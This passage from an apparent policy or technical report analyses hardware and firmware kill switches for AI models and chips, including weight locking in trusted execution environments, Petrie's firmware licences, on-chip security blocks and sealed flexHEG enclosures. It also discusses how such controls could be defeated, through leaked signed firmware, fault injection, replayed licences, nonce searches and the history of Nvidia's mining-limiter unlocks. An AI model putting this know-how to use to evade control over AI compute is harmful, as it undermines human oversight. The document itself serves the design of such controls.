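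The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a later scheme, CoreGuard, which also locks a language model by permuting the weights of its linear layers. Another, ConvShatter, disguises the weights of image networks and adds decoys. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), by Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, reports that researchers have since broken several lightweight disguises for weights, including one meant to fix the weaknesses of earlier ones. Anyone specifying a kill switch for a model whose theft would be dangerous should therefore use disguised weights only alongside other protections.

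### Protecting the whole model at full speed

The case for disguising weights depends on the 50-fold slowdown, which applies to TEEs that cannot use an accelerator. By 2026, some TEEs could use one. Liu and colleagues write that mature support for TEEs on GPUs is largely confined to recent Nvidia server chips. This is a problem for phone makers, but a data centre leasing an advanced model would probably buy such chips anyway.

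Performance has improved on phones too. TZ-LLM, a 2026 system, runs a language model inside TrustZone, the TEE on many phone processors, and lets the TEE use the phone's AI accelerator. Huang and colleagues report that TZ-LLM took 5.2–28.3% longer than an unprotected model to begin its answer and 1.3–4.9% longer to generate the rest.

Naskar's design, Tessera, would keep the weights encrypted in the shared memory that Naskar had read on the Jetson. A small circuit would decrypt them a piece at a time as the accelerator fetched them, and the decrypted pieces would exist only in the accelerator's on-chip memory, which the main processor cannot read.

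The manufacturer permanently fixes a private key inside each chip. The developer encrypts the model with a separate key, then puts that key and a fingerprint of the approved application in a package that only one chip can open. When an application tries to load the model, a secure area on the chip opens the package and compares the fingerprint with the application's signature. If they match, it sends the model's key to the decryption circuit; otherwise, loading stops.

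Decryption normally has to wait for the encrypted data. Tessera avoids most of the wait by using the key and the memory address to generate a stream of random-looking bits while the weights are still being fetched from memory. Once the weights arrive, the circuit combines them with the bits in one quick operation. Naskar timed the bit generation and the memory fetch on three existing machines. On the Jetson Xavier, generating the bits for a 64-byte block took 16.8 nanoseconds and fetching data from memory took 43.2. The bits would have been ready first on the other two machines as well.

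The final operation would add about two clock cycles to a transfer that takes 128, so Naskar projects a loss of 1.6% of memory bandwidth. Naskar calculated this figure from measured delays, because nobody has yet manufactured the chip. Naskar describes the modelled speeds as idealised upper bounds, since the model omits some causes of delay in real memory traffic. The circuit would be tiny, at an estimated 0.04 square millimetres.

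Tessera also does not detect changes to the encrypted weights, so an attacker with access to the memory could corrupt the model unnoticed. Naskar considers this the most important gap to close before anyone uses the design. Such corruption would be very serious in a medical device. It matters less for a kill switch, because corrupting the weights does not give the operator a copy that runs without permission.

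The lack of an expiry date matters more, since a package that opens today will still open next year. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) likewise proposes licences that tie weights to one device, but limiting how long the model can run there would take an additional mechanism.

### Making the permission run out

Li and colleagues say that TransLinkGuard authorises every request, by which they mean that the TEE has to take part in each one. This stops a copied model from working elsewhere, but nothing in their protocol makes the TEE check whether the owner still permits the model's use. If a customer's lease ended, the TEE would keep supplying correctly ordered inputs.

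The extra step needed is fairly clear from these designs, although it is an inference that Li, Chen and Naskar did not test. The TEE would hold the authoriser's public key and a one-way counter. Before each request, it would check for a valid licence naming the device and the model, deduct the request from the allowance, and only then perform its secret step. When the allowance ran out, the TEE would refuse further requests and erase the working keys from its memory. A new licence would let it start again.

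The same protected code must both check the licence and perform the secret step. If an ordinary program checked the licence and then called the TEE, the operator could skip the check by calling the TEE directly, and the lock would be no more secure than a licence check in ordinary software.

In Tessera, the licence check could go in the secure area that releases the model's key. Whenever the operating system interrupts the model to run something else, the chip erases the key from the decryption circuit, and the secure area has to supply it again before the model can resume. The secure area could require a current licence each time. However, the operator controls the operating system and could avoid interrupting the model, so the chip would also have to erase the key automatically after a set amount of computation.

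In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) built this kind of check on a microcontroller, the sort of cheap processor found in sensors and appliances. The provider encrypts the last three layers of a small image classifier, which make up about half of the model. It then signs a token that specifies a user and how many times that user may run the model. The protected part of the chip counts the runs and rejects any request beyond the limit.

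Each request also carries the user's signature and a number higher than the last one used, so that an old request can't be replayed. Kiri and colleagues tried repeating an old request, making a new one after the allowance had run out, and forging the link between a request and the model. The chip rejected all three. The protection added 0.83 milliseconds to a run of about 1.16 seconds, or 0.07%. Installing a new token took just under half a second.

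VECODI also began as a defence against theft. Someone with unlimited queries may be able to reconstruct a model from its answers, so the provider limits the number of queries. The provider can also use this limit as a kill switch by granting a few queries at a time and stopping renewal when it wants to shut the model off.

Two things limit what the result shows. The classifier takes up only 76 kilobytes, while LLaMA2-7B is roughly 180,000 times larger at two bytes per weight. Kiri and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the chip, which an operator who holds the hardware has plenty of time to attempt.

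The allowance in VECODI counts runs and has no end date, so a provider that wants to withdraw permission has to wait for the operator to use it up. The provider could send a new token with a lower limit, but the published algorithm puts neither a date nor a nonce in these tokens, so the operator could apparently present the old one again. Until the tokens include a date or nonce, the provider should allow only as many runs as it could tolerate being unable to cancel.

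TransLinkGuard suggests another way to limit use. If the provider computes the correction mB for every mask, it could send a limited supply of corrections and let the operator run out. This would be more cumbersome than a signed licence, which serves the same purpose and fits in a few hundred bytes. By a rough calculation, a model with 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide, would need about 260 gigabytes of corrections for every million tokens (words or parts of words) it processed. The TEE would also still need a counter to stop the operator from using the same masks twice.

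A model that computes wrongly without permission can also endanger honest users. In the worked example, a user who saw the answer 28 could not tell that it should have been 32. If a hospital's licence expired overnight, a locked diagnostic model might give plausible but incorrect results in the morning. VECODI avoids this by refusing the request. A TEE in a design like TransLinkGuard should likewise report that the licence has expired, and the surrounding software should stop showing results. The wrong arithmetic would then affect only an operator who had bypassed the warning.

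## Licensing the chip through its firmware

A kill switch for a model with openly published weights needs a lock on the chips. The quickest way to add one would be to change the firmware of chips that data centres already own. Petrie's 2024 paper describes such an update in enough detail to follow it from start-up to shutdown, but the update is still only a design.

### From start-up to the halt

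A licence in this design is a small file that names one chip and contains a serial number, an allowance in clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) and the authoriser's signature. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. A cycle count doesn't show what the chip is computing, but the design only has to switch chips on or off.

Suppose a chip with the ID A17 has already used licence 12, and its operator has loaded licence 13 into its memory.

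1. The chip starts up, and secure boot confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware.
2. The firmware finds licence 13. It checks that the licence names A17, that 13 is higher than any number already used, that the allowance is a sensible figure (not negative, for instance) and that the signature matches the authoriser's public key.
3. If any check fails and there is no other valid licence in memory, the chip reports this, requests more and refuses to compute.
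4. If the licence passes, the chip records number 13 as used, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for licence 14.

To renew licences, the operator sends the authoriser a list of chip IDs. The list can be emailed if necessary, so the procedure also works for an air-gapped site. The authoriser decides which chips to approve and signs their licences. Petrie suggests that the chips' manufacturer could distribute the licences from its existing servers without deciding who gets one.

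The example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second, it lasts 10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 667,000 seconds, or 7.7 days. Nvidia lists speeds of 1.125 to 1.755 billion cycles a second for one version of its H100, so the same licence would last 10.3 days at the lowest speed and 6.6 days at the highest. An operator can make a licence last longer by slowing the chip, but gets no extra cycles.

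A chip that runs continuously at 1.5 billion cycles a second needs about 47 licences a year, and a data centre with 10,000 such chips needs about 470,000. Software would have to do nearly all of the requesting, signing and loading.

A chip also loses the rest of its current licence whenever it powers off. If it restarts two days into the licence, the operator loses the remaining 5.7 days. To save the remaining time safely, the chip would need memory that only it could rewrite.

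### Closing the loopholes

Rollback protection blocks the old, licence-free firmware only after somebody has raised the chip's version counter. The factory can do this for new chips, but owners of chips already sold have to install the update and raise the counter themselves. Petrie wants attestation to prove that they have done so. The manufacturer might first have to add the counter's value to the attestation report.

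Owners also need a reason to install the update. Petrie suggests a legal order, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. None of this would sway a smuggler who already has the chips and never intends to deal with the manufacturer again. The smuggler's chips would keep running on the old firmware, so a firmware licence is much better at keeping track of new chips than at recovering lost ones.

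The serial number prevents reuse only if the operator can't restore an old record of used numbers. Having the chip sign the record doesn't help, because the old copy also has a valid signature.

The device ID ties a licence to one chip only if the operator cannot change it. Otherwise, a single licence could run thousands of chips. Petrie notes that a chip without a permanent ID could generate a random one and keep it in secure memory.

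The meter is harder to protect, because an operator with physical access might interfere with the signals it counts. Petrie proposes taking several readings and comparing them. The chip would discard the rest of its licence if they disagreed, for example if the cycle counter had barely moved while the chip transferred terabytes to and from its memory. An honest operator could therefore lose up to a week's allowance because of a faulty sensor, and the limit on false halts has to allow for this.

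The firmware must also check often whether the meter has reached zero. Petrie proposes attaching this check to operations that the chip performs frequently and can't easily do without, so that an operator can't arrange the chip's work to avoid it.

Serial numbers don't prevent stockpiling, since a saved licence is still unused. An operator with ten saved licences could run for another 77 days after the authoriser stopped issuing more. Petrie proposes that, before granting new licences, the authoriser require attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. However, the design also lets chips store several licences so that work isn't interrupted between renewals. Even one spare doubles the longest possible delay before a chip stops, from 7.7 days to 15.4.

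### Running out of fuses

Petrie prefers to record used licences in the one-time fuses that already hold the firmware version, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses can accept 100 licences in its lifetime. At 7.7 days per licence, the fuses would last 2.1 years.

Petrie proposes making each licence larger. For 100 fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days, so the authoriser might have to wait 18 days for a chip to stop.

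Restarts are a bigger problem, because each one discards the current licence and burns a fuse for the next. A chip that restarts once a week would use up 100 fuses in less than two years, however large its licences were. It could then accept no new licences, leaving an honest owner with a useless chip.

Alternatively, the chip can request permission with a new nonce each time it starts. The authoriser's signed reply lets the chip run for a set amount of computation before it has to request permission again. This uses no fuses and makes stockpiling pointless.

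The chip would need to sign the request with its own private key. Otherwise, a smuggler could send a request from a hidden chip and give the ID of an approved one.

The drawback of fresh requests is that no chip can restart without the authoriser. After a power cut at a site with 10,000 chips, every chip would have to send a request and wait for a reply before it could work. At an air-gapped site, somebody would have to carry the requests out and the replies back in. Fresh requests therefore seem better for a connected data centre with a reliable authoriser, while stored licences suit an isolated site that rarely restarts its machines.

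### What Nvidia's chips already have

Petrie rates two hardware features as highly important: firmware verification with rollback protection, and non-volatile memory that an attacker cannot easily modify. A chip that requests permission at every start doesn't need this memory for its licence records. Petrie rates attestation, duplicate meters and tamper protection as being of medium importance.

Nvidia describes much of this in its documents on confidential computing, its name for running work inside a TEE. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives the fullest account. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100, and Blackwell is its successor.

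| Feature | Importance | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and rollback protection | High | Yes | Yes |
| Memory the operator cannot easily modify | High | Yes, but spare space unknown | Yes, but spare space unknown |
| Attestation | Medium | Yes | Yes |
| Several usage meters | Medium | Counters exist, but not for licences | Counters exist, but not for licences |
| Protection against tampering | Medium | Basic physical attacks only | Basic physical attacks only |

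The chips have an identity suitable for licensing. Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100 and keeps the matching public key. It does the same with Blackwell chips, and according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, no software or firmware ever has access to the private key. Attestation usually happens once, when a job starts, but an authoriser who wanted proof that licences had been used would need it at every renewal.

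The usage meters are less promising because of the H100's full confidential mode. The chip already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data transfers and power use, and engineers could adapt these counters for licensing, according to the RAND analysis that Ansari cites. But Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the chip disables its performance counters in full confidential mode, because they might reveal what a customer is computing. A licence meter would have to read them internally without exposing them to anyone else. A simple count of clock cycles would reveal much less.

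The operator's host software can also turn off confidential mode, so an operator could trivially avoid a licence check that ran only in that mode. The check therefore belongs in the firmware that every chip loads at start-up.

Nvidia already restricts some returns to older firmware. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that Hopper systems using the confidential features cannot go back to version 1.7.1 or earlier once they have version 1.8.0, though this may mean only that Nvidia doesn't support the downgrade. An authoriser would need to know which, because the restriction would stop a hostile operator only if the chip itself blocks the older version.

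Older chips vary even within a single product line. During a parts shortage, Nvidia sold some cards from Ampere, the generation before Hopper, without an external security chip. These included a version of the A100, which was then widely used for AI. Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* states that these cards keep secure boot and rollback protection, but they lose firmware attestation and the ability to revoke a signing key. Such a card could run licensing firmware, but it couldn't prove to a remote authoriser that it was doing so. Anyone licensing an existing fleet would have to check part numbers as well as model names.

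Nvidia advertises its newer Vera Rubin systems as having a TEE that covers a whole rack of chips, with hardware attestation to ensure the system is "tamper-proof". This is a sales claim, so a buyer of a kill switch should ask which attacks "tamper-proof" covers.

### The year that passed

Petrie estimated that engineers could build a firmware-only proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, with deployment possible within a year. The estimates were rough because manufacturers do not publish the chip details that determine how much work is needed.

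Research from 2025 and 2026 still treats firmware licensing as a proposal. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* said firmware licences for current chips "may be possible". O'Gara and colleagues called research on licensing AI hardware "nascent" that same year, and Ansari's April 2026 survey discusses metering in terms of proposed designs and counters that could be adapted.

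Nobody has published a failed attempt to build Petrie's design, so the engineering may still be sound. But an outside researcher can't deploy it, because secure boot rejects any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. The manufacturer has to want the design, and an authoriser has to be ready to issue licences. Petrie hoped that chip companies would cooperate if governments let them sell licensed chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

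Each year without deployment weakens the case for firmware licensing. Petrie valued it as a stopgap until more secure hardware arrived, which he expected to take two to four years, so delay shortens the period in which it would be useful for new chips. It remains the only option for chips already in data centres. The licence format could stay the same on the new hardware, so work on issuing licences would carry over.

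### How Nvidia's mining limit failed

Nvidia has tried before to restrict what customers do with its chips. In early 2021, so many people were buying graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum that gamers couldn't find any in the shops. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that the new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half, and that Nvidia would sell miners a separate product.

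Nvidia first told journalists that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter". In a later statement, which appears in PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, it attributed this to a secure handshake between the driver (the software through which a computer controls the card), the chip and the card's firmware.

The card went on sale on 25 February. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia released a test version of the driver that lacked part of the limiter. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that the cards accepted the driver because Nvidia's signature on it was genuine.

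HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reported that Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already on other websites. The driver had no expiry date, so Smith expected miners to be able to use it indefinitely. The damage was not total, because the driver was for Windows while large mining firms mostly used Linux, and some of the other checks still worked. Nvidia soon restored the limit in a new driver, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, but miners with the March version had little reason to install it.

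Later versions of the limiter failed without any such mistake by Nvidia. In the summer of 2021 the company extended the limit to more expensive cards, and TechSpot reported that a mining program called NBMiner could recover about 70% of their full speed. In May 2022 NiceHash, a mining company, claimed to have unlocked the cards completely. TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked* relayed the claim but warned that its staff had no suitable card to test. NiceHash then announced a 90% unlock for cards with the third version of the limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. By NiceHash's account, every limited card could now mine at 90% or more of its full speed.

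The first version lasted less than three weeks before a serious breach, and the second lasted most of a year before anyone claimed a full unlock. That delay may have helped gamers, as the shortage had eased by mid-2022. A kill switch for AI chips that failed after a year might likewise be useful, but only if the authoriser had planned for it to fail.

The comparison favours licences in one respect. The mining limiter had to recognise one kind of computation among many, so an attacker could try to disguise it. A licence meter counts every cycle, so Petrie thinks it would probably be simpler to build. But Smith put the profit from an unlocked RTX 3060 at around $5 a day. A government that wanted 10,000 working AI chips would have far more to gain than a miner, and could afford much better engineers.

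### Trusting the manufacturer's signature

An accident like the one in March 2021 could happen with licensing firmware. Manufacturers need internal versions with some restrictions removed so that engineers can test chips. If a signed copy without the licence check leaked, it would run on every chip whose version counter permitted it.

A restriction would be harder to enforce on AI chips already in use than it was on the RTX 3060. According to Smith, every earlier driver for that card had included the limiter, so miners had no unrestricted version to go back to until Nvidia released one. Existing AI chips have unrestricted versions, and the manufacturer would have to block them all, then avoid releasing a new one with the same weakness.

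Corrected firmware may come too late for a chip that has stopped checking licences, because it no longer needs renewals and its operator can ignore any request to update. Among chips that still check licences, the authoriser can refuse to license any whose attestation shows an outdated counter, which would push honest operators to update before somebody on their staff tried the leaked version.

The manufacturer could also limit the damage in advance by making its internal firmware run only on named test chips, or only for a few days. Petrie recommends independent audits and a reward for researchers who report flaws privately. He doesn't want to leave testing to manufacturers alone, because they have reasons to keep costs down and avoid disrupting customers.

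Even perfect testing would not protect against the person who signs the firmware. In Petrie's design, the authoriser's public key is part of the firmware, so anyone who can sign a new version can replace that key with their own or remove the licence check. But this also lets the manufacturer replace the key by update if somebody steals the matching private key. The unmodifiable memory that O'Gara and colleagues want would protect the public key from a corrupt employee at the manufacturer, but would make it much harder to replace after a theft. The employee could also still sign firmware that doesn't check the key.

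The design is also vulnerable to an operator who attacks the hardware. It depends on a few checks: whether the firmware is genuine, whether the licence is valid and whether the meter has reached zero. Each check may happen at a single point in the chip, and an attacker who disrupts one at the right moment, for example by fault injection, doesn't have to defeat the rest. Petrie accepts that physical attacks could work, but expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also warns that well-resourced opponents might tamper with firmware licences.

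Nvidia doesn't promise protection at that level either. One of its technical posts on the H100 lists "physical attacks" among the threats that confidential computing addresses, but Nertney and Mandakolathur include only basic attacks, such as reading the data that passes between chips, and exclude sophisticated ones.

A firmware licence could therefore be worth having against the smugglers and covert projects in the worked requirement, if the only way round it were to modify chips one at a time. The requirement allowed an opponent to unlock fewer than 1,000 chips. Physical attacks might well stay within that limit, but a single leaked firmware file could unlock more chips than that in an afternoon.

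## Hardening the chip with many checks or a sealed enclosure

A firmware licence depends on a handful of checks, so one flaw or one well-aimed physical attack can let the chip run without authorisation. Two later designs try to remove that weakness. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes putting thousands of small circuits on the chip, each of which needs its own licence. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, use a single checking processor that the chip's data must pass through, and seal both the processor and the chip inside a protective box. Both designs need new hardware, and the published work on them consists mostly of plans.

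### Ten thousand small locks

A security block is a small circuit that withholds one operation the chip can't do without. The operation can be very simple, such as addition in one part of the chip, or a switch that sends data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Each block goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and the operation doesn't work.
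2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce. Ordinary circuitry collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them to the authoriser, usually through the operator.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory has wired permanently into the circuit. If it is valid, the block adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
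5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working again.

The design's security does not depend on anything outside the block. An operator who alters the nonces or licences in transit can only stop the chip. The main type of block also stores only a public key, so an attacker who photographed every layer of the chip would find no secret.

Most of each block is circuitry that checks signatures. A compact version needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, while the random number generator might need only 70 transistors. If the total is rounded up to 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. The blocks would take up little space, but fitting thousands of them into the layout could complicate the chip's physical design.

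The paper also calculates how likely a random nonce is to match one that the authoriser has already licensed. It assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licences per block per day and five years of use, and arrives at 36 trillion past licences. Those inputs give 3.65 trillion, so the printed figure is ten times too high. It would be right for the 10,000 blocks per chip that the paper assumes elsewhere. The correction lowers the chance of a match from about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup> to 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>, which makes no practical difference.

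If a faulty random number generator varied only 40 of the nonce's 128 bits, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible nonces, fewer than the number of past licences. An operator with a big enough archive could then often find an old licence that worked. The paper suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block.

The number of blocks also affects how much data leaves the site. The paper's estimate of 10 kilobytes of nonces per request fits a chip with roughly 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, the nonces would fill 160 kilobytes, and a site with 10,000 chips would send out 1.6 gigabytes at every renewal. Operators of an air-gapped site who worry about hidden data would have much more to inspect. The authoriser would also need powerful equipment, since a million such chips renewing twice a day would require about 230,000 signatures a second.

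### When redundancy helps

To unlock a chip, an attacker has to neutralise all the blocks without damaging the operations they control. If each attempt on a block has an independent 0.999 probability of doing this, the probability of succeeding on all 10,000 blocks is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 0.00005. The attacker would ruin about 22,000 chips for each one that worked.

If the attack succeeds with probability 0.9999, however, the chance rises to 37%. A chip with 10,000 blocks is extremely well protected against an attack that fails once in a thousand attempts, but rather poorly against one that fails once in ten thousand. Nobody can say which failure rate is more realistic until the blocks have been built and can be attacked.

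Even if the attack worked every time, unlocking 10,000 chips at one minute per block would take 190 years on one machine, or almost two years on a hundred machines.

These calculations assume that one failed operation ruins the whole chip. The protection would be much weaker if the operator could switch off the damaged areas and use the rest. With a success rate of 0.999 per operation, an attacker fails on ten of the 10,000 operations on average. If the chip could still be used after up to ten failures, 58% of attacks would produce a usable chip, instead of 0.005%.

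*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is inconsistent about how many blocks an attacker must defeat, requiring all of them in one passage and only a majority in another. Anyone specifying the blocks should ask how many failures the chip can tolerate. The paper proposes an audit to confirm that several blocks guard every path for data and computation, so that an operator can't write programs that avoid the blocks.

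The assumption that the blocks fail independently matters just as much. If a design error made every block accept the same malformed licence, an attacker could defeat all 10,000 as easily as one. With a 1% chance of such an error, the risk of a successful attack would be at least 1%, however many blocks the chip had. Adding blocks also doesn't protect against a stolen signing key. A disturbance to the chip's power supply might affect many blocks at once, so the paper recommends that blocks run their checks at random times.

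### Using several kinds of block

One remedy for shared flaws is to put different kinds of block on the same chip. If a flaw defeated half of the 10,000 blocks, the attacker would still have to defeat the other 5,000. With a 0.999 chance of defeating each one, the attacker would succeed on only 0.7% of chips. The paper suggests using several signature methods and sketches three blocks that differ more fundamentally.

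One block design has no random number generator, because it is hard to verify that a generator is truly random. Its nonce consists of the block's ID and a count of the licences the block has used. The block records the count in antifuses, tiny connections that stay open until a high voltage permanently closes them. Daily licences for five years would need 1,825 antifuses, and the paper proposes 2,000. A restart wipes the block's allowance, so the block then needs another licence. The 175 spare antifuses would cover about one unplanned restart every ten days. An attacker might stop the count from advancing by disabling the high voltage, which comes from outside the block.

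Another design avoids public-key signatures, which future quantum computers might be able to forge. The block and the authoriser share a secret 256-bit key, and a valid licence proves that its writer knows the key. But an attacker might extract the key from the chip, so each block should have a different key to prevent one stolen key from unlocking the other blocks. For a million chips with 10,000 such blocks each, the authoriser would have to store 320 gigabytes of keys and keep them secret.

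A block can even be built without cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. The nonce specifies 50 positions, and the licence must contain the bits at those positions. Licences for these blocks last a month, and by the paper's estimate each block would use about 100 in five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had saved all the licences would know about 25 of the 50 bits in a typical request. At one guess a second, trying every combination of the other 25 would take about a year.

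That estimate is too optimistic if the operator can keep requesting new nonces, because some require far fewer unknown bits than others. About one nonce in 84,000 would require ten or fewer. At one nonce a second, the operator would find one in about a day on average, then need at most 17 minutes to guess the missing bits. Taking an hour to generate each nonce would extend the average search to nearly ten years, but honest operators would also have to wait an hour after every restart.

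Mixing blocks makes the chip harder to unlock but gives it more ways to fail. The requirement worked out for published weights allowed one false halt per chip every 500 years. If any of 10,000 blocks can stop the chip, each may cause a false halt only once every five million years. This rate may be achievable for ordinary hardware faults, because the blocks contain 0.5% of the transistors and so might add only about 0.5% to the chip's failures. A design error or a lost licence could cause many more halts.

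### One processor between the chip and the world

David Dalrymple came up with the idea for FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, then commissioned a three-part study. Petrie and colleagues describe a small, general-purpose guarantee processor that sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can examine and block the data and instructions going in and out.

If the processor controls the only route into the AI chip, it can act as a kill switch by blocking everything sent to the chip when a licence expires. Petrie and Aarne call this arrangement an interlock. Its advantage is that its designers don't need to understand or trust the chip's internal workings.

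Unlike a security block, the guarantee processor could also limit the total computation used to train a model, or require certain safeguards before a model runs. It could hold the key to an encrypted model as well, so flexHEG could protect the leased model in the worked requirement. Security blocks would not stop the operator from copying that model's weights.

The flexibility puts more load on the processor, which has to handle data as fast as the chip exchanges it. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 with the rest of the machine. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting this traffic would take the equivalent of 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power respectively. Dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead. Placing the processor further from the chip's core reduces the data it has to handle but increases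 the wiring the enclosure has to protect. Ansari notes that the published designs don't show how much the interlock would slow the chip down.

Petrie and Aarne prefer to put a quick version in the network interface controller, the component that connects a chip to other machines. Some controllers can already handle 100 gigabytes a second and run their own programs. Companies other than Nvidia can also make them. Amazon, for example, is replacing Nvidia's controllers with its own in the NVL72, an Nvidia rack that holds 72 AI chips.

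Blocking the network controllers would interrupt a training run spread across many racks, but a model already loaded in one rack might keep running because the rack's 72 chips communicate through separate links that bypass the controllers. To stop it, the guarantee processor would also need control over those links or some other way to halt the chips.

Relying on one guarantee processor can create a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and take a majority vote. This could catch a backdoor in one processor, but Petrie and Aarne warn that adding manufacturers may increase the risk that a compromised processor sabotages the chip.

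### Sensing an intrusion

An attacker with physical access might try to wire around the guarantee processor, so the processor and chip need a secure enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see that somebody has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion and erases keys or disables the chip.

Tamper-evident enclosures would be simpler, because data centres could start with seals and the cameras they already have. Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt existing methods with two to ten person-years of work and have them ready to use within one to three years. They add that people reportedly broke some Cold War seals, but that breaking seals across much of a data centre would be hard to hide. A state that had seized the chips and expelled the inspectors would have unlimited time to study the hardware, and a talk description from BSides Las Vegas (2025),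 a security conference, warns that tamper-evident enclosures have limitations against such an opponent.

A tamper-responsive enclosure can have a fine electrical track running through its walls. Drilling or cutting into the walls changes the track's resistance or its capacitance (its ability to store charge). Another method sends radio waves around the inside and detects changes in how they travel. Researchers have built a radio prototype, but Petrie and Aarne note that its detection tests used only metallic probes. Further sensors could detect lasers, radiation, unusual voltages and sudden temperature changes.

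The sensors must work even when somebody unplugs the machine, so the enclosure needs a battery, but an attacker could wait for it to run down. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the design, considers making the loss of power trigger the chip's destruction. This would stop an attacker who waits, but a customer who left spare chips in a warehouse for too long would lose them. The memo also suggests keeping the chips powered during shipping.

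A sealed enclosure can avoid relying on a battery by deriving its key from its wall. Each wall has slightly different electrical properties, which circuits inside can measure and turn into a secret key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF. Drilling through the wall while the power is off changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key. But deriving the key may take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues therefore propose using the wall to derive the key at start-up and then switching to continuous monitoring.

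### Erasing keys or destroying the chip

The right response to tampering depends on what the switch protects. If the switch locks the weights, the enclosure has to erase the model's keys and any decrypted weights before the attacker can read them. The chip may survive, but the developer should not trust it again without an inspection. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device regularly report that it is intact, so somebody investigates if the reports stop.

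When the lock is on the chip, erasing its keys works only if the chip can't run without them. The manufacturer could use a key that depends on the enclosure to encrypt the firmware or calibration settings that the chip needs to start. But an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy could restore every chip of that type, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy. Petrie and Aarne therefore doubt that this would be enough against a sophisticated opponent.

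The alternative is to destroy the chip physically. The enclosure could release a stored electrical charge into the chip, using parts that engineers could add to existing machines. Manufacturers could instead build thousands or millions of antifuses into new chips, and closing these would permanently stop the chip from working. A more experimental proposal is to coat the chip with nanothermite, which produces intense heat when ignited. Operators would want evidence that none of these could go off by accident.

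### Heat and repairs

Security engineers have sealed small devices for decades, but AI chips produce far more heat and would overheat in an airtight box. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so a rack of 72 would produce about 86 kilowatts.

If the security barrier goes between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it encloses the cooler as well, the heat must have a way through it. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but has no straight path for a tool. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. Neither arrangement has an established design for AI chips.

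Repairs also limit how many chips a manufacturer can seal in one enclosure. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days with 16,000 chips, which is about one per chip every five years, or one every 26 days for a rack of 72. If we assume, for illustration, that one interruption in ten requires somebody to open the enclosure, a sealed rack would need opening every eight or nine months, and an enclosure with eight chips about once in six years.

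The rack could instead contain spare chips and never be opened. On the same assumption, about seven of its 72 chips would fail in five years, so a dozen spares would usually be enough. That would mean buying a sixth more chips, well above the 5% cost increase that Petrie and Aarne think developers could bear under regulation. Spares also work better in a rack like the NVL72, where every chip connects to central switches, than in Google's grid-like networks, where a failed chip is harder to do without.

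Large enclosures are easier to introduce because they can follow the standard dimensions of a server or rack. However, an attacker who gets through one wall reaches every chip behind it. If the limit is 1,000 unlocked chips, 14 successful attacks on full racks would exceed it.

### False alarms

Suppose each enclosure has a false alarm once every 500 years on average, and each false alarm destroys the chips inside. A site with 10,000 chips sealed individually would lose 20 a year. If it sealed the same chips in racks of 72, it would lose a rack about every three and a half years. The average loss is the same, but a customer with only one rack could lose all its chips at once.

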